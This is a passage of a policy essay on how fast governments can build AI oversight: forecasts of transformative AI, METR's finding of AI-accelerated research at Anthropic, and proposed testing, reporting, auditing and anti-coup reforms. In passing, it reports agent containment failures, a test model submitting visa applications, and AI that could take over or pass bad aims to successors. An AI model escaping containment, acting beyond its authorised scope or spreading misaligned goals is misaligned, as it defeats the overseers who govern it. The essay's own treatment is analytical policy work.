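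For a few weeks after the first shock, stricter regulation seemed possible. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that a senior White House economist suggested licensing AI models the way regulators approve new medicines. Within weeks, industry pressure had removed most of that opportunity, and the order that President Trump signed on 2 June was far weaker. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, it invites developers to submit their most advanced models for a security review, and the White House cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quotes a clause saying that the order must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing.

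By late August, LawAI reports, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents. At the end of September, Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in mid-October. In December, it and the companies agreed that the companies would hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, with further deadlines in January, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

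Three months from an accord to working auditors would be very fast. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord is nonbinding, so it repeats the British trade-off of accepting weak legal authority in exchange for quick results. It's too early to know whether the companies will meet the deadlines or how much the auditors will see.

Congress is slower. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht (2026) predicted in January that Congress would pass nothing important before the November midterm elections. He expected a short opening for legislation when the new Congress met in 2027, ending late that year when candidates for the 2028 presidential election began campaigning. Politicians have a reason not to settle an issue they want to campaign on.

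So far this looks like a good forecast for Congress, but less so for the White House. The events of 2026 have also produced stronger bills than Leicht's argument about waiting for human-level AI would suggest. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would let the government block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would also let it limit how fast a company's AI improves. Most of its measures would start after 18 months, but the government would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt AI development.

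If Congress passed the bill in October 2027, near the end of the opening Leicht describes, most of it would take effect in April 2029, about three months after the next president takes office. The new regulators would then have to learn their jobs. A crisis can shorten the debate, but the other stages still take time.

Job losses could provide the next shock, and Leicht doesn't think they have to be large. In ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis*, he suggests that a one-percentage-point rise in unemployment might be enough, especially if it falls on young graduates, because so many voters have children who hope for office careers. Legislators would then want laws about jobs, not superintelligence. For the 2027 opening, Leicht advises working out the best version of whatever politicians already want. For example, a law to help displaced workers might let the government obtain AI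 companies' data on how customers use their systems, which would also help it see how fast AI is advancing.

This is in some tension with Watney's recommendation to keep finished plans ready for a crisis. Leicht thinks that most proposals written now for governing superintelligence will miss the point. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) concluded that the opportunity created by ChatGPT, which was wasted, had been too small for campaigners' ambitions. The fast cases suggest a compromise. NASA inherited laboratories and people, and the test ban's negotiators used a short draft after removing the hardest question. Neither relied on a complete design for the distant future. Existing staff, a tested inspection method or a ten-page bill on incident reporting would be useful in almost any crisis.

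International reform is harder to start this way. The Centre for Future Generations thinks serious cooperation on AI may become possible only after incidents bad enough to force leaders to act. The Cuban missile crisis helped produce a treaty within ten months, but the negotiators had already been talking for four years. After Hiroshima, negotiators had to start from nothing and never reached an agreement. If an AI disaster comes before American and Chinese officials have done any preliminary work, the result is more likely to resemble the failed talks of 1946 than the treaty of 1963.

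### Could AI shorten the work?

AI can already speed up some of the paperwork. In 2025 the British government used an AI tool called Consult to sort more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, and its results nearly matched those of human officials. Similar tools could compare draft treaties, find contradictions in a bill or translate negotiating texts overnight.

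AI drafting tools don't remove the need for careful people. Digital Watch (2026) reports that South Africa published its first draft national AI policy in April and quickly had to withdraw it after reviewers found that it contained a lot of fake material. Whatever the cause, AI drafting tools are known to invent sources, and a government that publishes a bad draft can lose more time than it saved.

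Speeding up one stage may not shorten the whole process either. In the earlier eleven-year example, AI that made design and hiring ten times faster would cut the total to 7.4 years. But an organised government could already do the same work in seven years by running those two stages alongside the others. Speeding them up would then save no time, because the government would still have to wait for politicians to accept the problem, for the legislature to pass the law and for staff to gain experience. If AI had written the UN panel's first report in an afternoon, the process would have taken about 28 months instead of 32.

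AI could probably help more with inspections. If AI researchers found a reliable way to monitor a data centre without exposing its secrets, they might save years of work before a treaty. Officials could also practise on thousands of simulated incidents. This would shorten training, though the IAEA's experience with Iraq suggests that inspectors learn most from violations nobody anticipated.

Opponents of a reform will have the same tools. When the US telecommunications regulator asked the public about internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. That was before anyone could cheaply generate millions of different, well-argued objections. If a regulator has to read and answer them all, AI could make its consultation longer.

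## How much time remains and how to plan without knowing

Whether those lead times are short enough depends on when transformative AI arrives. Forecasts range from next year to the next century, partly because forecasters disagree about the speed of progress and partly because they are predicting different events.

### What forecasters expect, and when

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord reports several forecasts alongside his own. The table adds two that Lifland and colleagues made in November 2026.

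| Forecaster | What AI will be able to do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, January 2025 | Outthink almost all humans at almost everything | Most likely 2026 or 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Replace all of a company's human AI researchers | Probably during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Beat top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
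| Daniel Kokotajlo, earlier in 2026 | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030 |
| Toby Ord, 2026 | Take over the world if its aims were bad, and double the pace of science and technology | Median 2038 |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | Do all remote work | Median 2045 |

Even if AI replaced AI researchers in 2027, the pace of science might not double until 2038, although the automated researchers would have to achieve surprisingly little in those eleven years. Ord's 80% range for the arrival of transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years, with a 10% chance that it comes sooner and a 10% chance that it comes later.

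Even Kokotajlo, who is well known for expecting advanced AI soon, gave a broad forecast, as Ord reports it. The most likely year was 2028, but the chance of arrival by then was only 27%. By US presidential term, the chances were 28% for the present one (ending in January 2029), 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. Ord thinks telling a minister "four years" would misrepresent this forecast, because most people would hear "between three and five". He prefers to say that nobody knows, and that advanced AI could arrive next year or six presidential terms from now.

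Those figures are already out of date. Kokotajlo had given 28% for the whole presidential term, but the November range he gave with Lifland and their co-authors starts at 35% before 2028.

The group's forecasts have also changed substantially in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that by April Kokotajlo had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and less than three months later they published the November forecast. A minister who rewrote the national plan after each large change would have rewritten it three times in a year.

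Over a longer period, forecasts have mostly moved earlier. In *“Long” timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, Toner recalls when it was reasonable to argue about whether advanced AI might arrive within a couple of decades or whether preparing for it was a waste of time. Toner cites a 2016 essay that used 8,500 words to justify a chance of more than 10% by 2036. Ord, who is fairly moderate by current standards, now has a median of 2038, only two years later. The average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about five years away over a five-year period.

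### Faster progress at Anthropic

The main reason for November's change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. METR tentatively guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

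The doubling is a rough figure. Lorica notes that estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The measurements also favour tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up starting with the first reasoning models in 2024, but similarly warns that progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much.

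Anthropic has a safety threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended its securities filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the observed acceleration was already enough to meet it.

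METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with private data and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, even though a company about to sell shares has a reason to make its progress look fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

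OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a goal its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025. The company may miss it, but a government that takes the goal seriously has about fifteen months to prepare.

Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's figures that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast. This is roughly what 80% of a doubling comes to if the causes multiply:

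2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

In August, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. They then used several methods to forecast when AI could replace a company's human researchers, and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods rely heavily on METR's estimate and on data from Anthropic. If the doubling turns out to be a factor of 1.4, most of the forecasts will be wrong for the same reason.

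Even if the doubling is real, it may be weak evidence about what happens after AI has automated AI research. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that people with long timelines usually expect trouble at exactly that stage, for example in collecting data from fields outside AI research, and METR did not study it. Tadepalli also suspects that computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration, since METR ruled out only the computing power used for training. If so, part of the doubling depends on companies continuing to buy more chips.

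Davidson (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report*. METR's findings strongly persuaded him that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately that an intelligence explosion will follow. Mowshowitz describes much larger reactions from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI might take over within six to twelve months.

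### Would self-improvement become an explosion?

AI that speeds up AI research causes an explosion only if research speeds up faster than discoveries get harder. Suppose one generation of AI takes twelve months to develop, and each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each generation is also 1.3 times as hard to develop as the last, the next two take 10.4 and then 9 months, and progress keeps accelerating. If each is 1.7 times as hard, they take 13.6 and then 15.4 months, so progress slows even though AI is doing more and more of the research.

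In July 2026 Ord thought the explosion was possible but unlikely. He gave these reasons:

- AI is good at writing code, but code may not be what limits research. Somebody also has to choose the right experiments, notice important conceptual problems and invent new designs, and he had not seen AI do this well.
- Even AI with the full range of research skills might run into growing complexity or fundamental limits.
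- The biggest recent gains came in mathematics and programming, where a system can try a problem thousands of times and check each answer. An AI learning to run a profitable café this way might first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.
- Companies increased computing power quickly at first by spending more and diverting chips from other uses, and they can't do that forever.

Ord also doubts that superintelligence would transform the economy immediately. It might resemble a brilliant graduate, who would be the best applicant for any entry-level job but a poor choice to run Apple. Learning a company's culture and living through a business cycle take time, and he thinks this could add from six months to twenty years, depending on the job.

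The evidence since July goes partly against Ord's view. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Davidson argues that a doubling of speed, achieved mainly through extra AI labour, rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent acceleration, though such a shortage could still appear later. But Chan and Huamani quote METR's understanding that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, which fits Ord's distinction between code and judgment. Anthropic's researchers described signs that this limitation could change soon. AI's recent successes with famous mathematical problems also fit Ord's view, because mathematics is the best example of a field with checkable answers.

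Ord doesn't find the absence of an explosion very reassuring. A temporary burst of progress could still outpace safety research, or extend one company's lead from one year to several. A model with bad aims could pass them on to the successor it helped to design. And if five years of progress happened in one, people might never see the smaller accidents that normally lead to regulation. That last danger matters a great deal to legislatures, since the institutions created fastest in the past century mostly followed a shock.

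### What is a slow reform worth?

Ord compares a government in this position to the mayor of a town beside a volcano. Some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten or more. The mayor would be irresponsible to choose the later date because it is more convenient. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts soon, and it also needs to start on earthworks to divert the lava, which it will have time to finish only if the eruption comes later.

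How much to spend on a reform depends on the chance of finishing it in time. If a reform is worth nothing until it is finished, its expected value is its value when finished multiplied by that chance.

On Ord's figures, a five-year reform has about an 80% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives, and a twelve-year reform has about a 50% chance, because his median is twelve years away. The slower reform is therefore the better choice only if it would be worth more than 1.6 times as much when finished (0.8/0.5). Many twelve-year reforms, such as a treaty with inspectors, could easily be worth ten times as much as something a ministry can do in five years.

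Ord gives a 50% chance that the window is longer than 12 years and a 10% chance that it is longer than 100. He doesn't give a figure for 35 years, but interpolating between these two gives a rough estimate of 30%, because 35 is almost exactly halfway between 12 and 100 in proportional terms (each number is a little under three times the one before). Other reasonable curves through the same two points give 26% to 33%. A 35-year programme would have to be worth about 2.7 times as much as the five-year reform.

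The next table shows the same estimate for other lead times and compares it with Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, which Ord gives by presidential term. The comparison is loose because the two forecasts cover different events.

| Reform ready in | Chance it is in time (Ord) | Chance it is in time (Kokotajlo, before November) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Over 90% | 72% |
| 6 years | About 74% | 37% |
| 10 years | About 56% | 24% |
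| 25 years | About 36% | About 10% |

A 25-year reform has to be worth about twice as much as a six-year one under Ord's figures, and nearly four times as much under Kokotajlo's. That difference matters, but it is smaller than their reputations suggest. A planner who trusts both equally can average the columns, which gives a ten-year reform a 40% chance. Ord similarly writes that people could do much worse than to mix several experts' forecasts.

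A high chance of very early arrival also need not change the choice between two longer reforms. Suppose a planner thinks there is an even chance that transformative AI arrives next year, and otherwise accepts Ord's figures. The five-year reform's chance of finishing in time falls from 80% to 40%, and the twelve-year reform's from 50% to 25%. Because both chances halve, the slower reform still has to be worth only 1.6 times as much as the faster one. The chance of early arrival does favour work that can finish within months, such as an emergency plan, over anything that takes years.

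The calculation undervalues reforms that are useful before they are complete. If a half-built twelve-year reform would be worth 30% of the finished version, its expected value rises from 50% to 65% of its full value. The finished version then needs to be worth only about 1.2 times as much as a five-year reform that is useless until finished.

### The world at the end of a long window

A slow reform also has to suit the world as it will be when the reform is ready. Ord points out that by 2035 American export controls could have given China thirteen years of strong incentives to build its own chip industry. China might also have invaded Taiwan, which makes most of the West's advanced chips. Inspectors who count chips by monitoring a few friendly manufacturers would then miss the chips made elsewhere.

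If AI causes double-digit unemployment, voters may support laws that no legislature would consider now. Ord therefore wants people who plan for transformative AI to arrive late to be more open to proposals that look politically impossible today, and less willing to give up their principles to please the current leaders of companies and governments. He also wants them to avoid predictions that will make them look foolish if transformative AI doesn't arrive in 2027.

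Ord thinks individuals can each prepare for only some of the possible dates, as long as governments and funders together cover the whole range. A civil servant who can improve a testing unit this year should do that, and someone with a rare chance to build an organisation over ten years should usually take it. He guesses that if a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that transformative AI arrives first. People may feel foolish if events overtake years of their work, but that doesn't mean they made a bad decision.

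Slow projects can be worth so much partly because their growth compounds. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members give part of their income to charity. Seventeen years later it has more than 10,000 members, and Ord estimates that it has done thousands of times as much good as he could have done alone. Projects that grow like this are rare, and founders who succeed are more likely to write about it. But a slow project only has to be worth a few times more than a quick one to justify the wait.

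### Which work should come first?

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Ord asked whether an hour of work is worth more now or later. The main reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness: people understand distant problems poorly. Someone who spends a decade on one danger may find that another was worse, or that better tools would have made the work easy. He thought research on a specific risk could be worth less than a tenth as much if done early as it would be later.

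Other kinds of work are more valuable early. A movement heading in the wrong direction should find out before it has trained hundreds of specialists. A person who learns a useful skill at 25 can use it for longer than one who learns it at 45. An early hour spent recruiting others might eventually produce a hundred hours of work. Ord therefore recommended spending the following decade mostly on choosing a direction, building skills and attracting people and money, and leaving most of the specific research until later.

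He assumed that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away, as surveys then suggested. Twelve of those years have passed, and his own median for transformative AI is now twelve years away, so by his reasoning a larger share of effort should now go to direct work. General-purpose resources are still valuable, because trained officials can work on whatever the problem turns out to be. But a programme that is still mainly recruiting people to recruit others in 2026 has probably waited too long to shift to direct work.

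Ord was least sure about what he called serial depth, the extent to which steps must be done in order, however many people are available. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, for example. He noted that the examples he knew from business lasted a couple of years at most, but public institutions have much longer ones. Nuclear inspectors needed a treaty before they could inspect anything, and then decades of experience before they could find secret programmes. Serial depth is therefore a stronger reason to start early in government than in the research Ord had in mind.

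### Is Ord's range too wide?

Ord argues that informed people give very different dates and nobody can judge all their evidence, so anyone who confidently chooses a narrow range must believe that equally able people are mistaken. Most of the forecasters he cites give wide ranges themselves.

One objection to giving all forecasters equal weight is that some are more reliable than others. In Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts, company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen. But 18 months is a short test, and people who predict the next model well may not be good at predicting when society will change. The AI Futures Project's large revisions are another reason not to trust any one narrow range.

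The later part of Ord's range seems to hold up better than the earlier part. He published his estimate of a 20% chance for the next five years before METR's assessment. If that chance is really 40%, a five-year reform keeps 60% of its value instead of 80%, which is a substantial loss but not enough to rule the reform out.

One reader of Ord's essay objected that his markers of transformative AI, such as mass permanent unemployment and AI that could take over, could arrive at very different times. The objection is a problem for a single forecast but useful for planning, because institutions have different deadlines. An employment ministry has to be ready before the jobs disappear, even if AI capable of taking over is still ten years away.

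Another reader agreed that forecasts should be broad but thought most people should still prepare for transformative AI to arrive early. An early arrival is more dangerous, and it is easier to plan for because less will have changed by then. Work aimed at an early date also tends to remain useful later, so a testing unit built for 2028 will still be useful in 2040. Work aimed at a late date, such as a treaty due in 2050, is less often useful if AI arrives early.

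If transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, work that helps only in that case has to do four times as much good there as other work does in the remaining 80% of cases to be equally worthwhile. At a 40% chance, it has to do only 1.5 times as much good. After November, that makes the case for early work considerably stronger.

The advantage can be larger while few people work in the field. Ord expects AI safety and governance to attract more people later, so an extra person probably achieves more now. In some cases, he thinks this matters more than the risk of finishing too late. He also thinks governments give far too little attention to the possibility that AI arrives soon, whereas specialists in AI risk may have put too much of their effort into it. An official who starts on an emergency plan and a researcher who starts on a ten-year treaty project could therefore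 both be doing neglected work.

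## Which reforms matter most for a short, medium or long window

The official with an emergency plan and the researcher with a ten-year treaty project both have to choose particular reforms. Most of the candidates now have a price, a draft law or a working example somewhere, so it is possible to compare them by asking four questions:

- How soon would the reform do something useful, even if unfinished?
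- Could advanced AI do the job later, without much harm from the wait?
- Would it help in many different futures, including ones where AI progress slows down or another country takes the lead?
- How much harm could an incompetent or malicious government do with it?

Reforms that would work quickly in an emergency are often easy to abuse. A law that let a president halt any AI project by decree could work within a day, but the president could also use it to ruin a critic's company. Technical advice for legislators is almost impossible to abuse, but it can't stop a cyberattack.

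### Government testing of AI models

A testing body gives AI models dangerous tasks under controlled conditions, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and tells the government what the models can do. It can start work within a year, as Britain's did. Its results are useful whether a government wants strict rules, wants none yet, or is negotiating with China. AI will probably run most of the tests eventually, but a government that relies on a company's AI to test that company's models has no independent check on them.

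The American centre, CAISI, is short of money. IFP, a think tank that Watney co-founded, puts CAISI's funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million, a third of it from a loan. Watney thinks a fully working centre would cost $84 million a year, more than five times as much. IFP estimates that even a limited version, running basic tests and writing basic standards, needs $26 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican sponsoring a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Britain's AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year in 2025, though Britain's economy is roughly an eighth the size of America's.

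Some proposals would expand CAISI's work. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a bill telling it to track how far AI systems can research and develop their own successors. This deserves priority because it would help a government estimate how much time it has left. Watney also suggests a "frontier capabilities observatory" that would use very large amounts of computing power to test the limits of the strongest models on dangerous tasks. This would give hospitals, banks and others more time to prepare before such abilities became cheap.

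FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a larger institution at the Commerce Department. The department has a role in nearly two-fifths of the recommendations in Trump's AI Action Plan. Contractors run most of America's national laboratories, which allows the laboratories to pay engineers more than the civil service can. A new laboratory would take years to set up, so a government that fears it has only two years should fund CAISI first.

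### Reports from companies and employees

Companies can publish information about their models or report it privately to a government office. California and New York mostly require publication, which lets outside researchers check the information but is unsuitable for trade secrets or instructions that an attacker could use. Winter and Bullock would have companies send sensitive material to the federal government, since most states can't store or analyse it securely.

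The EU asks for more than the American states do. Under its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, companies write a detailed safety framework and a report on each model, and the European AI Office receives some of these documents. The companies also promise a first report within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach.

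The White House is building a voluntary system. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is designing a channel for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late reports, but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting, on 15 October. Trump calls the September accord "morally binding", so a company that hid an accident would be breaking a promise. The task force has 120 days, ending on 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI.

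Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports, if the law protects them from dismissal. California's AI law gives special protection only to staff whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. An engineer who happens to find a problem must rely on older state law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. The EU's protection also depends mainly on a breach of the law. Winter and Bullock point out that in April a company could probably have legally released a model as good at finding security flaws as Claude Mythos without warning anyone. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, would cover reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public safety.

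Reporting and whistleblower protection cost little and could start within months of a law passing. Delaying them also makes little sense, because no later AI can reconstruct an accident that nobody recorded. The main risks are leaks of company secrets and occasional lawsuits from disgruntled former employees.

### Staff for agencies and legislatures

Testing and reporting both require people who understand the results. The Trump administration launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to recruit about a thousand technologists into government, mostly for two years. CBCF's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) notes that June's executive order gave the federal personnel office 60 days to widen hiring routes for the force's cybersecurity specialists.

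The government also needs to clear the people it hires faster, because a top-secret clearance commonly takes about eight months, a third of a two-year window. Watney proposes a reserve of engineers whom the government could clear quickly and who could move from AI companies into public service and back. He also notes that many founders and employees of the leading AI companies were born abroad, and that the government has no quick way to clear them for classified discussions. A president could change most of these rules without Congress, which makes this one of the fastest reforms available.

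However, faster checks could let in a foreign spy, and an engineer who hopes to return to OpenAI has a reason to test OpenAI's models leniently. A ban on testing models from a recent or likely future employer would help, though it would be awkward when only a handful of companies employ most of the experts.

Legislators need advice that doesn't come from AI companies or the president. Reopening the Office of Technology Assessment at its old budget would cost $45 million to $50 million a year in today's money, and a few dozen experts could be answering questions within a year. Legislators can already use AI to answer many of the same questions, but someone still has to notice when a company's AI gives advice that favors the company.

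Better advice won't remove every obstacle. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Committees had understood the bills well enough to approve them, so a lack of expertise was probably not the only thing holding them up.

### Auditors and an accident investigator

Outside auditors can do some of this work without joining the government. An audit usually checks whether a company kept its own promises, so a company with a weak safety plan could pass. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* compares independent verification to a crash test because it checks whether the product is safe enough, and the same company could fail it.

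Stan reports that the six companies in the White House accord (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have promised to hire auditors and form internal safety-monitoring teams by 31 December, and to adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January. They have set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring auditors by signing a contract, even if no audit has been done.

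Auditors have more reason to be lenient if the companies they audit choose and pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies took fees from the banks whose mortgage securities they rated, and gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. The AI market is even more concentrated. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an article on one of the current bills, estimates that the bill's top tier contains roughly five companies. If each pays about the same, an auditor that offends one could lose a fifth of its possible income. A regulator could weaken this incentive by assigning auditors to companies and paying the auditors from a common levy.

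An accident investigator's job is to find out why something went wrong. Watney's model for this is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The board costs roughly $140 million a year and can't make rules or impose fines. Its reports can't be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes witnesses somewhat more willing to talk. An AI version would need a law giving it access to records, but Congress could start with a few investigators inside an existing agency.

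The aviation board usually takes one to two years to finish a major investigation. At the present pace of AI development, a report that took that long would describe an obsolete model, although the bad decisions behind the accident might still be common. An AI investigator should therefore publish preliminary findings within weeks. AI could help search millions of lines of activity records, but investigators would need secure copies of those records from the day of the accident.

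### The three bills in Congress

Three proposals, none of which has passed, would turn parts of this list into federal law. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up testing for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
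| Stage in December 2026 | Revised bill | Announced 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who would test models | Private verification organisations | Private verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Checks on companies' safety plans, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Federal safety standards, limits on the pace of AI progress, and liability for models' unintended actions |
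| Likely start | July's text allowed 180 days to write the main rules | Probably a year or more to build a licensing office | Emergency powers almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

The estimate for the MONITOR Act is a guess based on the time agencies usually need to write rules and hire reviewers.

The FRONTIER Act would mostly build a private industry of verifiers, with a small government office to license them. FAI, a think tank that supports the bill, likes that technical standards could change without a new law. Under the July version, as described in Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier would have had continuous access to the largest companies' unredacted records and would have had to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. If Congress passed that text in October 2027, the main rules would be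 due in April 2028. The regulator would then have to license verifiers, so the first full assessments could hardly come before late 2028.

July's text also had a flaw that matters for a long window. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put its heaviest duties on companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending. The regulator could raise these thresholds but not lower them. As DeepSeek's cheap model suggests, better algorithms might let a small company build a dangerous model well below the thresholds. Only Congress could then extend the law to cover it.

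The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most capacity of its own. Evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, which matters if the main danger is AI that speeds up research inside a company. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight, so it could effectively ban fully automated AI research. With $15 million a year, CAISI is far from ready to do this. Congress would have to increase CAISI's budget on the day it passed the bill, or most of the 18 months would be wasted.

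The MONITOR Act would require government approval before any advanced model could be released. Hashim and colleagues see this as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. In September, before announcing the bill, Schiff praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

China shows that a government can set up a form of licensing quickly. Its regulators published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final rules took effect that August. Many public chatbots must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. But the rules also require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and much of the testing concerns political content. Leaders in another country could also use a licensing office for dangerous models to control political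 content.

All three American bills leave stronger state laws alone, but the July version of the FRONTIER Act barred states from adding their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties for frontier developers. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law is useful only if it replaces a costly and confusing patchwork of state rules. In a letter with other campaign groups, ARI (2026) calls for mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states can exceed. Uniform rules would be simpler for companies, but a law that cancelled state rules immediately and delayed the federal ones for 18 months would leave a gap, possibly when rules were most needed. Congress could avoid this by replacing state rules only once the federal ones were working.

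Narrower bills could take effect sooner. A July proposal (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) would let AI companies agree to delay or limit a high-risk model if they gave written notice first. Watney worries that antitrust law currently discourages such agreements. The proposal needs no new agency and almost no money, but companies could abuse it by claiming that a cheap competitor is dangerous.

### Limits on using AI to seize power

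A would-be dictator has usually needed the cooperation of thousands of soldiers, clerks and police officers, some of whom refuse. Capable AI could replace many of those people. A legislature could require government AI to refuse clearly illegal orders. It could also require records that officials can't alter, and approval from several people for any change to an automated force's instructions.

These limits would cost little, and a government could write many of them into its next contracts with AI companies. They would be useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly, but they have to be in place before anyone attempts a coup. In June the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) listed agreements with eight leading companies to put their AI on the military's classified networks. The July version of the FRONTIER Act excluded lawful federal activity from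 its definition of catastrophic risk, so it would have done little about misuse by the government.

The opposite danger is that an AI company gains a veto over an elected government. If a model refused a lawful order to defend the country, its developer's opinion would replace the public's. A court or an independent panel should therefore help decide which orders count as clearly illegal, and soldiers should be able to override the model's mistakes through a recorded procedure.

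Watney is interested in using zero-knowledge proofs to let congressional committees and inspectors check an AI system's recorded reasoning without reading all of it. These proofs can show that a statement about a document is true without revealing the document, so they might prove that an agency's AI had followed a rule while keeping ordinary deliberations private. The method would need several years of research and testing before anyone should depend on it.

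### Government use of AI tools

Agencies that use AI could answer the public faster, check companies' reports and find security flaws in their own systems. Access is cheap for now. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US federal agencies a year's use of its products for $1. Training staff, securing data and checking results cost much more, and a low introductory price can leave an agency dependent on one supplier.

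A government could do this within months, and better AI would make each later stage easier. It should therefore begin with tasks where mistakes are easy to find and reverse. Australia's Robodebt scheme, a much simpler system than today's AI, shows the risk of doing otherwise. It used averaged income data to demand money from more than 400,000 welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing, and the government later had to refund them. Watney worries that a major scandal over government use of AI could block useful improvements for years.

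### Income support and tax

If AI destroys many jobs, people will need money before anyone has designed the ideal welfare system. Britain announced its pandemic furlough scheme, which paid most of the wages of people who couldn't work, on 20 March 2020 and took the first claims a month later. It could move this quickly because employers already sent payroll data to the tax authority whenever they paid their staff. The United States added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits, partly because many states' old computer systems couldn't calculate a share of each person's wages.

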